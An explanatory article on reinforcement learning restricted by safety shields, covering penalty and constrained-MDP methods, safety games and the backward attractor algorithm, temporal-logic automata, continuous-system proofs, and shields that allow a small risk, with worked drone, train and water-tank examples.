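# Reinforcement Learning Restricted to Actions Verified as Safe

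## What does it mean to learn under a hard safety constraint?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent tries an action, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that yield the most reward over time. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, data-centre cooling and medical treatment. An agent that learns this way will also try harmful actions, because at first it cannot tell them from harmless ones.

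One remedy is to remove unsafe actions before learning starts. An algorithm analyses a mathematical model of the environment to find which actions could lead to harm in each situation, and the agent then learns using only the remaining actions. The precomputed record of allowed actions, together with the mechanism that enforces it, is called a "shield" in computer science or a "safety filter" in control engineering.

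### Learning by trial and error

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) give the example of a delivery drone on a grid of cells. If the drone heads north from a cell beside a building, it reaches the next cell north with probability p, and the wind carries it into the building with probability 1 − p.

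A policy is a rule that says which action, or which mix of actions, to take in each state. (The verification literature says "scheduler" or "strategy" for the same thing.) To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole course of events, and that number is the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting therefore favors reaching rewards sooner. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return.

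Someone who knew all the probabilities and rewards of a small MDP could calculate that policy directly. Reinforcement learning is for the case where they are unknown. Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms and still the usual textbook example, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action: the current estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes a in s, receives r and lands in s′, it corrects the entry:

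Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate η sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Suppose the current entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 4, γ is 0.9 and η is 0.5. The new evidence gives an estimate of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the entry moves halfway there, to 3.3.

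For a finite MDP, the table converges to the true values, and so yields the best policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and η shrinks suitably. Trying every action conflicts with safety. But an agent that always took the action with the highest entry might never discover a better one, so learning algorithms make it explore. A common rule, called ε-greedy, picks the action with the highest entry most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.05 and four actions, an agent in a state with one disastrous action will take it on more than one visit in a hundred, even after learning that it is disastrous. Könighofer and colleagues point out that even an agent that stops exploring after training and only exploits what it has learned has no guarantee against unsafe choices.

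### Penalties, cost limits and blocked actions

Könighofer and colleagues sort methods for safer learning into three families. The designer can shape the reward so that unsafe behaviour earns less of it, add a separate cost signal and limit it, or block unsafe actions as they come up. These methods handle a rare catastrophe differently, as a small example shows.

Suppose a drone can take two routes to its customer. Flying through a gap between two buildings is quick and earns a reward of 10, but on one flight in a thousand a gust throws the drone against a wall, and a crashed delivery earns nothing. A detour earns 9 and never ends in a crash. If the designer subtracts a penalty C for each crash, the gap earns 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × C on average, or 9.99 − 0.001C, which is more than the detour earns whenever C is below 990. Even with a penalty of 500, fifty times the reward for a delivery through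 the gap, the best policy is to fly through the gap, and the operator should expect about ten crashes over 10,000 deliveries.

A penalty of 1,000 would keep this drone out of the gap, but calculating that figure required the crash rate and both rewards, which a designer seldom knows beforehand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) instead uses bounds on the rewards. It assumes that each action has one certain outcome, that an unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps, and that the agent then receives −C at every step forever. Before the violation the agent can earn at most r_max per step, while a safe course earns at least r_min per step. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that any C above (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max makes the safe action preferable. This result can fail when outcomes are random, because the penalty needed then also depends on how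 likely a violation is. In the drone example, halving the crash rate roughly doubles the penalty needed to keep the drone out of the gap.

The designer also cannot rely on a very large penalty alone. *ROSARL* (2023) notes that penalties that are too small produce unsafe behaviour, while ones that are too large can slow learning. In the experiments of *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), heavier penalties reduced violations, but every trained agent violated the constraints once the experimenters removed the safety filter.

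The agent also learns about a penalty only by incurring it. It has about a 90% chance of making 100 trial flights through the gap without a crash (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). After 100 flights without a crash, it would reasonably value the gap at 10 and the detour at 9, whatever penalty the designer wrote into the reward.

The second family measures safety separately from reward. In a constrained MDP, each step has a reward and a nonnegative cost, and the agent maximises expected return while keeping expected total cost within a limit d. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular formulations, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the return and familiar algorithms carry over. Many of these algorithms use a Lagrangian multiplier λ. They maximise the return minus λ times the amount by which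 average cost exceeds d, and they raise λ while that excess is positive. The multiplier therefore acts as a penalty weight that adjusts automatically, in response to average cost alone.

If each crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, the gap is well within the limit, because its expected cost is 0.001. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a more extreme example, a policy that incurs no cost in 90 out of 100 episodes (complete runs of the task) and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25. They also trained policies with five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, and found that the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of those policies also exceeded the limit on mean cost, so their results reflect poor training as much as a poor criterion.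 Constrained policy optimisation, one of the five algorithms, provides better evidence against the criterion, because on one task it met the limit with a mean cost of 19 but still averaged 139 in its worst tenth of episodes.

A well-chosen cost can do better than this. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one, over a run of T+1 states. If the expected sum is at most zero, then the expected number of unsafe visits and the probability of any unsafe visit are both at most δ. Without discounting, these bounds hold exactly. The chosen level of risk that remains could be removed by using costs that are never negative and a limit of exactly zero, because such costs can average zero only if practically no run incurs any. But according to *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement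 Learning* (2023), designers usually set the limit above zero, which is incompatible with a hard requirement on every state. An agent that must learn the costs from experience also can't respect a limit of zero while it is learning them.

Blocking, unlike a penalty, removes the gap from the drone's options once a model shows that entering it can lead to a crash, in training as well as in use. A hard safety constraint is a requirement that must hold throughout, whatever the reward. In the strict form given by Wachi and colleagues, the cost must stay within its threshold with probability 1 at every step. If the reward for the gap rises from 10 to 10,000, the penalty of 1,000 is again too small to keep the drone out, but the gap stays blocked. The constraint does reduce the reward the drone can collect. With the original reward of 10, the best safe policy, meaning the one with the highest expected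 return among all that satisfy the constraint, is the detour. It brings in 9 per delivery, while the gap would have brought in 9.99 before counting any damage.

### Verify first, learn afterwards

To prevent even the first accident, somebody has to know an action is unsafe before the agent tries it, so this knowledge can't come from the agent's own experience. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) treat external knowledge as a precondition for exploring without ever visiting an undesirable state.

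In the two-step scheme, the external knowledge is a model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety. The first step uses formal verification, in which algorithms prove statements about every possible behaviour of a system, to find the bad actions in each state of the model. The second step is learning, which optimises a reward. The first step can be done without any information about that reward.

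*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) explains why it does not do everything in one step, using the example of a robot that has to cross a room while a janitor wanders at random. The robot must not run into the janitor, and it should use as little fuel as possible. Fuel use depends on the floor surface. The paper assumes that the movements of both are known, the janitor's as probabilities. For the fuel use of each action, the robot has only a lower and an upper bound, and it learns the true figure by driving over the surface.

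Verification alone cannot minimise the robot's fuel costs here because they are not known in advance. If they were, multi-objective model checking could handle both the costs and the safety requirement, and no learning would be needed. Q-learning alone would discover the costs, but the robot would collide with the janitor while exploring. Junges and colleagues therefore first compute a set of choices within which the robot is safe, meaning in their setting that the probability of collision does not exceed a stated limit. They then run Q-learning within that set.

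Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, arrive at the same division by a different route. Their example is an autonomous car. Its fixed rules, such as keeping to the correct lane and never running a red light, are available when engineers design the controller. Its passengers' preferences emerge later, and a learning algorithm can learn them from rewards. The scheme seems attractive mainly because a designer can often write down what must never happen long before anyone can say what good performance would be, and the two kinds of knowledge can come from different sources.

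Current software automates much of the routine work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a workflow for small grid worlds in which the program generates the model, computes the risk of every state-action pair, and passes the learner a yes-or-no mask over its actions at each training step. The user supplies the safety property and doesn't need to read the model.

### Safety and liveness

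That property has to be exact, because an algorithm will reason from it. Verification distinguishes two basic kinds of property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any run that violates it has a finite initial part after which no continuation could satisfy the property. "The water level never falls below one litre" is a safety property, and so is another example from Alshiekh and colleagues, that a valve, once opened, stays open for at least three seconds. Even "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because if the drone has not arrived after 30 minutes, the failure is final.

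Without a deadline, "the drone eventually reaches its target" is a liveness property, meaning that something good must happen at some point. Any finite stretch of behaviour could still continue into a run that satisfies it, so a drone that has circled for a thousand hours hasn't yet violated it. A shield therefore has no moment at which to step in and prevent a violation, which is why the method deals mainly with safety properties. Könighofer and colleagues do give shields an indirect role in liveness. A shield can keep the drone out of states from which it can no longer reach the target, such as those with an empty battery, and an agent that explores enough at random will then eventually get there.

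Engineers commonly write such requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step". Alshiekh and colleagues build up the formula

G(r ∨ X g)

which holds if at every step either r is true now or g is true at the next step. Let r stand for "the track ahead is clear" and g for "the brakes are on", and the formula becomes a rule for a train: whenever the track isn't clear, the brakes must be on one step later. Two consecutive steps are enough to prove a breach, so this is a safety property. The simplest and most common form is G ¬crash, "at no time a crash". Even that has consequences well ahead of the danger, since a car that is heading for a cliff has to brake while the edge is still far off, and finding those earlier bad actions is the verifier's main job.

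### Origins

The idea of disabling some of a system's options and letting it choose among the rest predates its use in learning. In 1987 Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded supervisory control theory, in which a supervisor disables certain events in a discrete system, such as a production line, to keep its behaviour within a specification. In 2002 Julien Bernet, David Janin and Igor Walukiewicz introduced permissive strategies for infinite games, which allow a set of moves in each position instead of prescribing one. In 2015 Wen and colleagues let a reinforcement learner choose within such a strategy in an adversarial environment, and Junges and colleagues did so in a random one. The same year, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a "shield" to a reactive system, one that responds continuously to inputs, to enforce safety properties while the system runs. Alshiekh and colleagues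 applied the name and the idea to reinforcement learning in a paper posted in 2017. They compute the shield from a coarse abstraction of the environment, so the computation doesn't grow with details irrelevant to safety, and the learner can be a neural network as well as a table.

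## How does verification find the bad actions?

Checking whether the next step could end in disaster would come too late to save the car heading towards a cliff. Verification therefore works backwards from the unsafe states. It first finds the states from which harm can no longer be ruled out, then the actions that may lead into them. This calculation allows no risk, so a requirement that tolerates a small probability of harm needs a different one.

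### An opponent in place of chance

If even one violation is unacceptable, every possible outcome matters, however improbable. The verifier therefore discards the probabilities and keeps only the set of states that action a can lead to from state s, Post(s, a) = {s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0}.

The standard approach is then to have an imaginary opponent, called "the environment", select the outcome instead of chance. The agent picks an action a in state s, the environment picks any state in Post(s, a), and play continues from there. On the drone grid of Könighofer and colleagues, for example, the agent in cell 3A picks "north", and the environment moves the drone either to 3B, directly north, or to 4B, where the south-west wind may carry it.

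This is a safety game. The agent wins if play never reaches an unsafe state, and otherwise the environment wins. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does.

Outcomes in the MDP are random, but treating the environment as an opponent covers every possible sequence of them, and for a finite MDP it gives exactly the right answer. Suppose the environment can force a visit to an unsafe state within k moves, and let p be the smallest positive transition probability in the MDP. Whatever the agent does, the probability of a violation within k steps is then at least pᵏ. With p = 0.001 and k = 3, this bound is one in a billion, which is still above zero. Conversely, a strategy that wins against every choice of the environment also stays safe under every sequence of random outcomes. The states from which some policy is safe with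 probability 1 are therefore the states of the winning region.

The game is also useful when the probabilities are unknown, for example when, as Könighofer and colleagues mention, there is too little data to estimate them. In one of their demonstrations, they model a second drone as trying to collide with the first, so the guarantee holds however the second drone flies. Wen and colleagues give an example with two robots on a square grid, where the way the other robot chooses its moves can be unknown. The robots take turns and must never share a cell. The other robot must move to a neighbouring cell each turn, while the learner's robot may also stay where it is.

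The order of the moves matters because the player who moves second knows more. If an action may move the agent one cell or two, and two would be fatal, the action is bad for an agent that must choose before knowing the distance, but fine for one that can see beforehand that it will move only one cell. Könighofer and colleagues let the agent move first, while Alshiekh and colleagues have the environment supply an observation before the agent responds. The designer has to choose the order that matches what the real agent knows when it acts.

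### The backward algorithm

To solve the game, the algorithm builds up a set D of dangerous states:

1. Put every unsafe state into D.
2. Examine each state outside D. If every action there may lead into D, so that Post(s, a) contains a state of D for each a, add the state to D.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.
4. The states outside D are the winning region W. In each of them, allow an action a only if all of Post(s, a) lies in W.

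An action is ruled out if it has even one possible bad outcome, and a state stays out of D as long as at least one of its actions has not been ruled out. Since D only grows, the algorithm stops after at most as many rounds as there are states. The final set is a fixpoint, meaning that another round would leave it unchanged. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) calls this set the "attractor", because the environment can draw the play from anywhere in it to an unsafe state. The round in which a state joins D is the number of moves within which the environment can force a violation from there.

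A row of five cells illustrates the algorithm. Cell 5 is unsafe. "Left" moves the agent one cell, except in cell 1, where it stays put. "Right" moves it one or two cells. Cell 4 is slippery, so any action there may end in cell 5.

| Cell | "Left" may lead to | "Right" may lead to | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 | left, right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 or 4 | left |
| 3 | 2 | 4 or 5 | left |
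| 4 | 3 or 5 | 5 | none (dangerous) |

At the start, D contains only cell 5. In the first round, the algorithm adds cell 4, because both of its actions may lead to cell 5. It leaves out cells 1 to 3. From cell 3, for example, "left" leads safely to cell 2. In the second round, the algorithm checks cells 1 to 3 again, now counting cell 4 as dangerous. Taking "left" still avoids D from each of these cells, so the algorithm adds nothing and stops. The winning region is cells 1 to 3.

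The shield blocks "right" in cell 3 because the move may take the agent directly to cell 5. It also has to block "right" in cell 2, because the agent may land in cell 4, where no action is safe. A check that looked only one step ahead would allow that move, since no single step from cell 2 reaches cell 5. The agent may still go right from cell 1, since even moving two cells takes it only to cell 3, from which it can turn back.

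A small change to the example shows how strict the worst-case view is. Suppose the whole row is slippery, so that any action in any cell may carry the agent one cell to the right. Cell 4 joins D in the first round as before. Cell 3 joins in the second, because both of its actions may now lead to cell 4. Cell 2 joins in the third and cell 1 in the fourth, which leaves the winning region empty. An agent that starts in cell 1 and always tries to go left would reach cell 5 only if it slipped four times in a row. If each slip had a probability of one in a thousand, that would happen once in a trillion attempts, but the algorithm has discarded these probabilities. Könighofer and colleagues note that when no safe action exists, there is no shield to compute, and the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement if possible.

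### Why the list of allowed actions is right

An agent that starts in W and takes only allowed actions always has an allowed action to take and never reaches an unsafe state. Each state in W is outside D, so at least one of its actions has no outcome in D. Every outcome of that action is also in W, so the claim follows by induction.

The list is also maximally permissive, meaning that it rules out no safe policy. If the shield blocks an action in a state, at least one of the action's possible outcomes lies in D, from which the environment can force a violation, so no policy that is safe against all outcomes could take that action there.

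This second argument assumes that the model is accurate. Alshiekh and colleagues use a coarse abstraction that may include outcomes that never occur in reality. For every action their shield blocks, they therefore construct an MDP that agrees with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, and in which the action would make a violation possible whatever the agent did afterwards. The blocked action may be harmless in the actual environment, but the abstraction and the observations alone aren't enough to establish this.

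### Linear time

If implemented as written, step 2 re-examines every transition in each round, so a game with n states and m transitions could take about n × m operations. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes the standard improvement, which gives each state a counter that starts at its number of actions. Whenever a state joins D, the algorithm goes back along the transitions that lead into it and crosses off the actions they belong to, unless it has already done so. Each time it crosses off an action, it subtracts one from the counter of the state where that action starts. A state joins D when its counter reaches zero.

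In the row of five cells, with only cell 4 slippery, the counters of cells 1 to 4 start at two. Working back from cell 5, the algorithm crosses off "right" in cell 3 and both actions in cell 4. The counter of cell 4 drops to zero, so cell 4 joins D. Working back from cell 4, the algorithm crosses off "right" in cell 2 and finds "right" in cell 3 already crossed off. It then stops, and the crossed-off actions are the ones to block.

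The algorithm examines each transition at most once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the game graph. The environment's task is to reach an unsafe state, so from its side the problem is a "reachability game". In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on games on graphs, Fijalkow (2026) describes the linear-time algorithm for these games as the book's most fundamental result.

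### From bad behaviour to bad states

The algorithm needs a set of unsafe states to start from. "No crash" gives one directly, but many safety properties concern a sequence of events. For example, the train rule from the previous section, G(r ∨ X g), requires the brakes to be on one step after any step at which the track isn't clear. No position of the train breaks this rule by itself, and having the brakes off breaks it only if the track wasn't clear one step earlier.

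The remedy is to add the relevant part of the past to the state. An automaton does this. It is a small machine with finitely many states that moves from one to another at each step, according to what has just happened. For the train rule three states are enough:

- In "nothing due", the automaton stays where it is while the track is clear and moves to "brakes due" when it isn't.
- In "brakes due", it moves to "failed" if the brakes are off. If they are on, it returns to "nothing due" when the track is clear and stays in "brakes due" when it isn't.
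- It never leaves "failed".

A run of the train breaks the rule exactly when the automaton reaches "failed". This construction works for every safety property in linear temporal logic, because any violation can be detected after finitely many steps.

The verifier next takes the product of the model and the automaton. Each state of the product pairs a model state with an automaton state, and both parts update together at each step. With 1,000 model states and three automaton states, the product has at most 3,000 states. Every pair that contains "failed" is unsafe, and the backward algorithm runs from those pairs as before. The shield may allow the train to coast at one position when nothing is due but block coasting there when the brakes are due, so it has to track the automaton's state while the agent acts.

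Alshiekh and colleagues work through a larger case, a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to one litre flows out each second, and between one and two litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. For closing, the formula is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

and opening has a matching one. The automaton has to record whether the valve is open or closed and how many more seconds it must stay that way. Its product with a model of the water level has 602 states, including one for all failures and one for all behaviour that the model rules out.

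In the solution, the shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds and can add two litres each second. When the water gets low, the shield requires the valve to be open until the level reaches at least 4 litres, since the tank can lose three litres before a closed valve may open again. Neither number is in the specification, but both follow from the limits on the flow and the three-second rule. A person could have worked them out here, but this quickly becomes hard when several rules interact.

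An action in the product can also be bad without being certain to cause harm. In one state that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, closing the valve leads to a failure unless the water level stays the same for a second. The model allows the level to stay the same but doesn't guarantee it, so the shield blocks "close".

### What a complicated formula costs

Solving the game takes linear time, but the game must be built first, and its size depends on the formula. Wen and colleagues single out an easier case, formulas of the form φ₀ ∧ G φ₁, where φ₀ and φ₁ refer only to the present step and the next one. For these, computing a maximally permissive strategy takes time linear in the number of transitions and in the length of the formula. "Never a crash" and the train rule both have this form.

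The valve rule isn't in the form that takes little computation, because checking it requires looking three steps ahead. A designer can often convert such a rule to that form by adding a counter to the state, which for the valve would track the seconds since the last switch. Wen and colleagues similarly make a robot return regularly to one of two cells by counting its moves since the last visit and requiring the count to stay below a limit.

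Wen and colleagues give a doubly exponential worst-case running time for safety formulas in general, the same as for arbitrary formulas of linear temporal logic. The reason is the size of the automaton. A formula of length n can create on the order of 2ⁿ different combinations of open obligations. An automaton that can guess which of them will matter needs only about that many states. But a shield has to act on what has happened so far, so its automaton must track whole sets of these combinations, and there can be 2 to the power 2ⁿ such sets. That is 256 sets for n = 3 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6.

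Checking whether a finished controller can fail is easier than finding every safe choice, which a shield requires. Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model checking of safety properties*, show how to search for violations without the doubly exponential automaton.

The doubly exponential figure is a worst case, and the automata for the train and the valve are tiny. Safety rules that people write by hand tend to be short. The model is often the larger problem, because each feature the designer adds multiplies its number of states.

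### Continuous systems

The positions and speeds of real trains and drones vary continuously, so no table can list all their states. One approach is to divide the continuous range into cells and solve the game on the cells. Another is to replace the table with a formula and prove the formula correct.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain the second approach with a train that has to stop before a point e on the track. The train is at position x and has speed v. At each control cycle the driver either brakes, at rate B, or accelerates, at rate A, and the next cycle begins after at most T seconds. A braking train needs a distance of v²/2B to stop, so it can still stop in time as long as

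x + v²/2B ≤ e

This inequality describes the winning region. The train may accelerate only if the same inequality will still hold after T seconds of acceleration:

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e

This formula expresses step 4 of the backward algorithm. The environment determines the cycle length, which in the worst case is the full T seconds. Suppose a train travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, accelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared, and has a cycle that lasts at most one second. It needs 200 metres to stop, and it may accelerate only if at least 230.4 metres remain. Between those two distances, the train is still safe, but it may only brake.

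The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The statement to prove has the form

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

According to *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the formula means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies Init, makes any of the control choices in Ctrl and then follows the differential equations in Plant, it always remains in states where Safe is true. The star stands for any number of repetitions.

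Proving this requires finding an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, implies safety and stays true after every cycle. For the train, the stopping-distance inequality is such an invariant, and the proof assistant KeYmaera X can check the proof. Finding an invariant for a complicated machine takes skill, which the backward algorithm doesn't require. But one proof covers all positive values of A, B and T, and hence every train of this kind. The finished shield only has to evaluate an inequality.

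Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes the safe set and is the closest continuous counterpart to the backward algorithm. It starts with a function that is positive where the system violates its constraints. Working backwards in time, it computes for each state the highest value the function will reach under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. According to *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), the iteration runs until the values converge, and the states with values of at most zero form the safe set.

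*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods with hard guarantees, reports that the computational effort grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions and becomes infeasible beyond four. Even a drone that flies only in a vertical plane has six: two coordinates, two velocities, a tilt angle and its rate of change. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 100 million points in four dimensions and a trillion in six.

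Set-based reachability analysis scales better. For most set representations, the computation it needs grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions. It encloses all states that an action may lead to in a simple shape, such as a polytope. The action passes if the whole shape lies inside a region where some controller can keep the system indefinitely. Because the shape is usually somewhat larger than the true set of outcomes, it may extend outside the region even when every real outcome lies inside, so the check can reject a safe action.

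Proofs can be too cautious in the same way. In another example from Feng and colleagues, the track has an unknown slope that may speed up the train by at most F, and the simplest safe rule assumes a braking rate of B − F everywhere. With F = 0.2, the train in the example above would have to reserve 250 metres instead of 200, even on level track. Krasowski and colleagues allow for such cases by defining the actions that a method verifies as safe as a subset of those that are safe. The verified set may therefore lack actions that the best safe policy would use.

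## What changes when a small risk is allowed?

A requirement that allows no risk can leave an agent without any safe action, as in the row where every cell was slippery. A designer who finds this too strict can accept a small probability of harm. The requirement then becomes

P(the agent ever reaches a bad state) ≤ λ

where λ is the risk threshold and the probability is for the whole run, counted from its start. At λ = 0 the backward algorithm still gives the right answer. Above zero, verification can no longer go through the states and mark the bad actions in each, because whether an action is acceptable depends on what the agent does elsewhere.

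### Actions that are bad only together

When a small risk is allowed, whether an action is safe can depend on which actions the agent takes in other states. Junges and colleagues show this with an MDP that offers a choice in only two states. The agent takes a or b in s₀, and c or d in s₁. The threshold λ for the probability of reaching the bad state, s₂, is 0.3. A policy that takes a and c exceeds it, reaching s₂ with probability 0.36. The other three combinations (a with d, b with c, b with d) stay within the threshold.

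Each of the four actions therefore belongs to at least one safe policy, but a shield that allows all four also allows a together with c. A permissive strategy lists the allowed actions state by state, so to be safe it has to leave out a or c. Leaving out a rules out the safe policy "a with d", and leaving out c rules out "b with c". Neither of the two resulting lists contains the other, so no single list is the most permissive.

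This can't happen when no risk is allowed, because risks of zero still add up to zero.

A set of actions is a conflict set if no safe policy takes all of them. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is a conflict set. The example has one minimal conflict set, {a, c}. One could describe the safe policies exactly by listing the minimal conflict sets, but Junges and colleagues prove that the number of these sets can grow exponentially with the number of states.

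The proof uses a chain of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ in which only the last state is bad. In each earlier state, action a moves the agent to the next state with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a harmless dead end, while action b always moves it to the next state. A policy that takes b in k of the n earlier states reaches the bad state with probability 0.5ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If the threshold λ is 0.5^(n/2 + 1), the agent can take b in n/2 − 1 states without exceeding it, but not in n/2. Any n/2 of the b actions therefore form a minimal conflict set, so there are at least 2^(n/2) such sets. There are six for n = 4 and about 138 billion for n = 40.

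Junges and colleagues conclude that an exact representation is probably not feasible. Their lemma is about lists of forbidden combinations, though, and in this chain a short rule that allows b at most n/2 − 1 times can replace such a list. To follow the rule, a shield has to remember how many times b has been taken. Junges and colleagues note that memory could in theory prevent conflicting choices, but their own strategies are memoryless, like a table with one row per state.

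### Solving for a safe list

Without memory, the task is to find one good list among many. Junges and colleagues give it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. For each state s and action a there is a variable y(s, a), which is true if the list allows a in s. For each state there is also a number p(s) between 0 and 1, which stands for the risk from s if the agent makes the worst choices that the list allows. The solver has to satisfy four constraints:

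1. p(start) ≤ λ.
2. In every state s, y(s, a) is true for at least one action a.
3. In every bad state, p(s) = 1.
4. If y(s, a) is true, then p(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′.

The first constraint is the safety requirement, and the second ensures that the agent always has an allowed action. The third sets the risk of a state where the harm has already happened. The fourth carries this risk back to earlier states by making p(s) at least as high as the risk of the most dangerous allowed action in s. The learner may choose any allowed action, so the highest of these risks has to stay below λ.

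In the example with four actions, if the solver allows both a and c, the fourth constraint requires p(s₀) to be at least 0.36, but the first requires it to be at most 0.3. The solver therefore has to set the variable for either a or c to false.

Junges and colleagues prove that every solution gives a safe list and that every safe list corresponds to a solution. But a list with a single safe action in each state is also a solution, and it would leave the learner nothing to decide. Their prototype therefore keeps adding actions until no more fit. The result is only locally maximal: in the example, the search ends with a list that lacks a or one that lacks c, depending on which action it tries first. (Junges and colleagues go on to search through further lists after learning on the first.)

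A designer can also state which actions matter most. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) give each action a penalty for forbidding it and look for the safe list with the lowest total penalty. If the penalty is 2 for a and 1 for c, the best list forbids c. They also prove that lists that vary at random, for example by forbidding c on some visits and allowing it on others, can achieve strictly more than fixed lists.

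Either way, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The zero-risk game, by contrast, takes linear time.

Counting allowed actions can also be misleading. Junges and colleagues noticed in their experiments that highly permissive lists often left the agent able to reach few states. The solver can freely allow every action in a state the agent never enters, which raises the count without giving the agent more freedom.

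### Judging each step afresh

Könighofer and colleagues judge each action when it comes up, which avoids the search for a list. They explain this choice with a chain of states S0 to S4. In each of the first four, action A moves the agent safely to the next state, while action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves the agent to the next state. The probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 0.1. An agent that takes B once just meets this requirement, but taking B twice raises the risk to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

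Suppose the agent has reached S1. Könighofer and colleagues describe three ways to decide whether it may take B there:

- **Option 1:** Allow B, because the agent can still meet the requirement by taking A from then on.
- **Option 2:** Allow B only if the agent didn't take it in S0.
- **Option 3:** Never allow B.

They choose Option 1. They consider Option 2, the approach of permissive strategies, conservative and hard to compute, and object that it blocks actions because of earlier risks even if nothing went wrong. Option 3 works on this chain, but in general it can block every action in a state even though safe policies exist. They argue that Option 1 also keeps the idea behind the zero-risk shield, which allows any action after which the agent can still satisfy the specification.

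They acknowledge that the same reasoning applies again in S2 and S3, so the shield allows B every time. An agent that always takes B reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.344, more than three times the limit.

The requirement limits the risk of the whole run, and a shield that doesn't keep track of earlier risks can't enforce that limit. Such a shield ensures only that each action, taken by itself and followed by the safest possible behaviour, has an acceptable risk. The argument for ignoring past risks still has some force, because an agent that has survived B in S0 is in exactly the same position as one that took A, and its next B is no more dangerous.

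The criticism that permissive strategies are conservative is also fair, at least for strategies without memory. On this chain, such a strategy can allow B in only one of the four states, chosen in advance. An agent that passes that state without taking B cannot take it later, even though doing so would be just as safe.

Step-by-step shields are easy to compute. Let x_h(s) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching a bad state from s within h steps. It is 1 in a bad state, and 0 in any other state when h = 0. Otherwise

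x_h(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x_{h−1}(s′)

The sum is the risk of action a, and the shield allows a if this risk is at most a threshold ε. The calculation time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon h. On the chain, x_h is zero in S0 to S3 because A carries no risk. B therefore has a risk of 0.1 in each of these states, and the shield allows it when ε = 0.1.

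The horizon is finite because an event with even a tiny probability at each step will almost certainly happen given unlimited time. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting it to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs. If the agent still reaches a state where every action's risk exceeds ε, a fallback takes over, such as braking, landing or taking the safest available action.

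One experiment tested shields with different levels of allowed risk, ε, on a drone that had to deliver a package between buildings. In each cell, there was a 5% chance that the wind would push the drone off course. The horizon was 20 steps. With ε = 0, the drone learned to fly around a building. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster and earned higher rewards with these two shields than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. Lower values of ε led to fewer violations.

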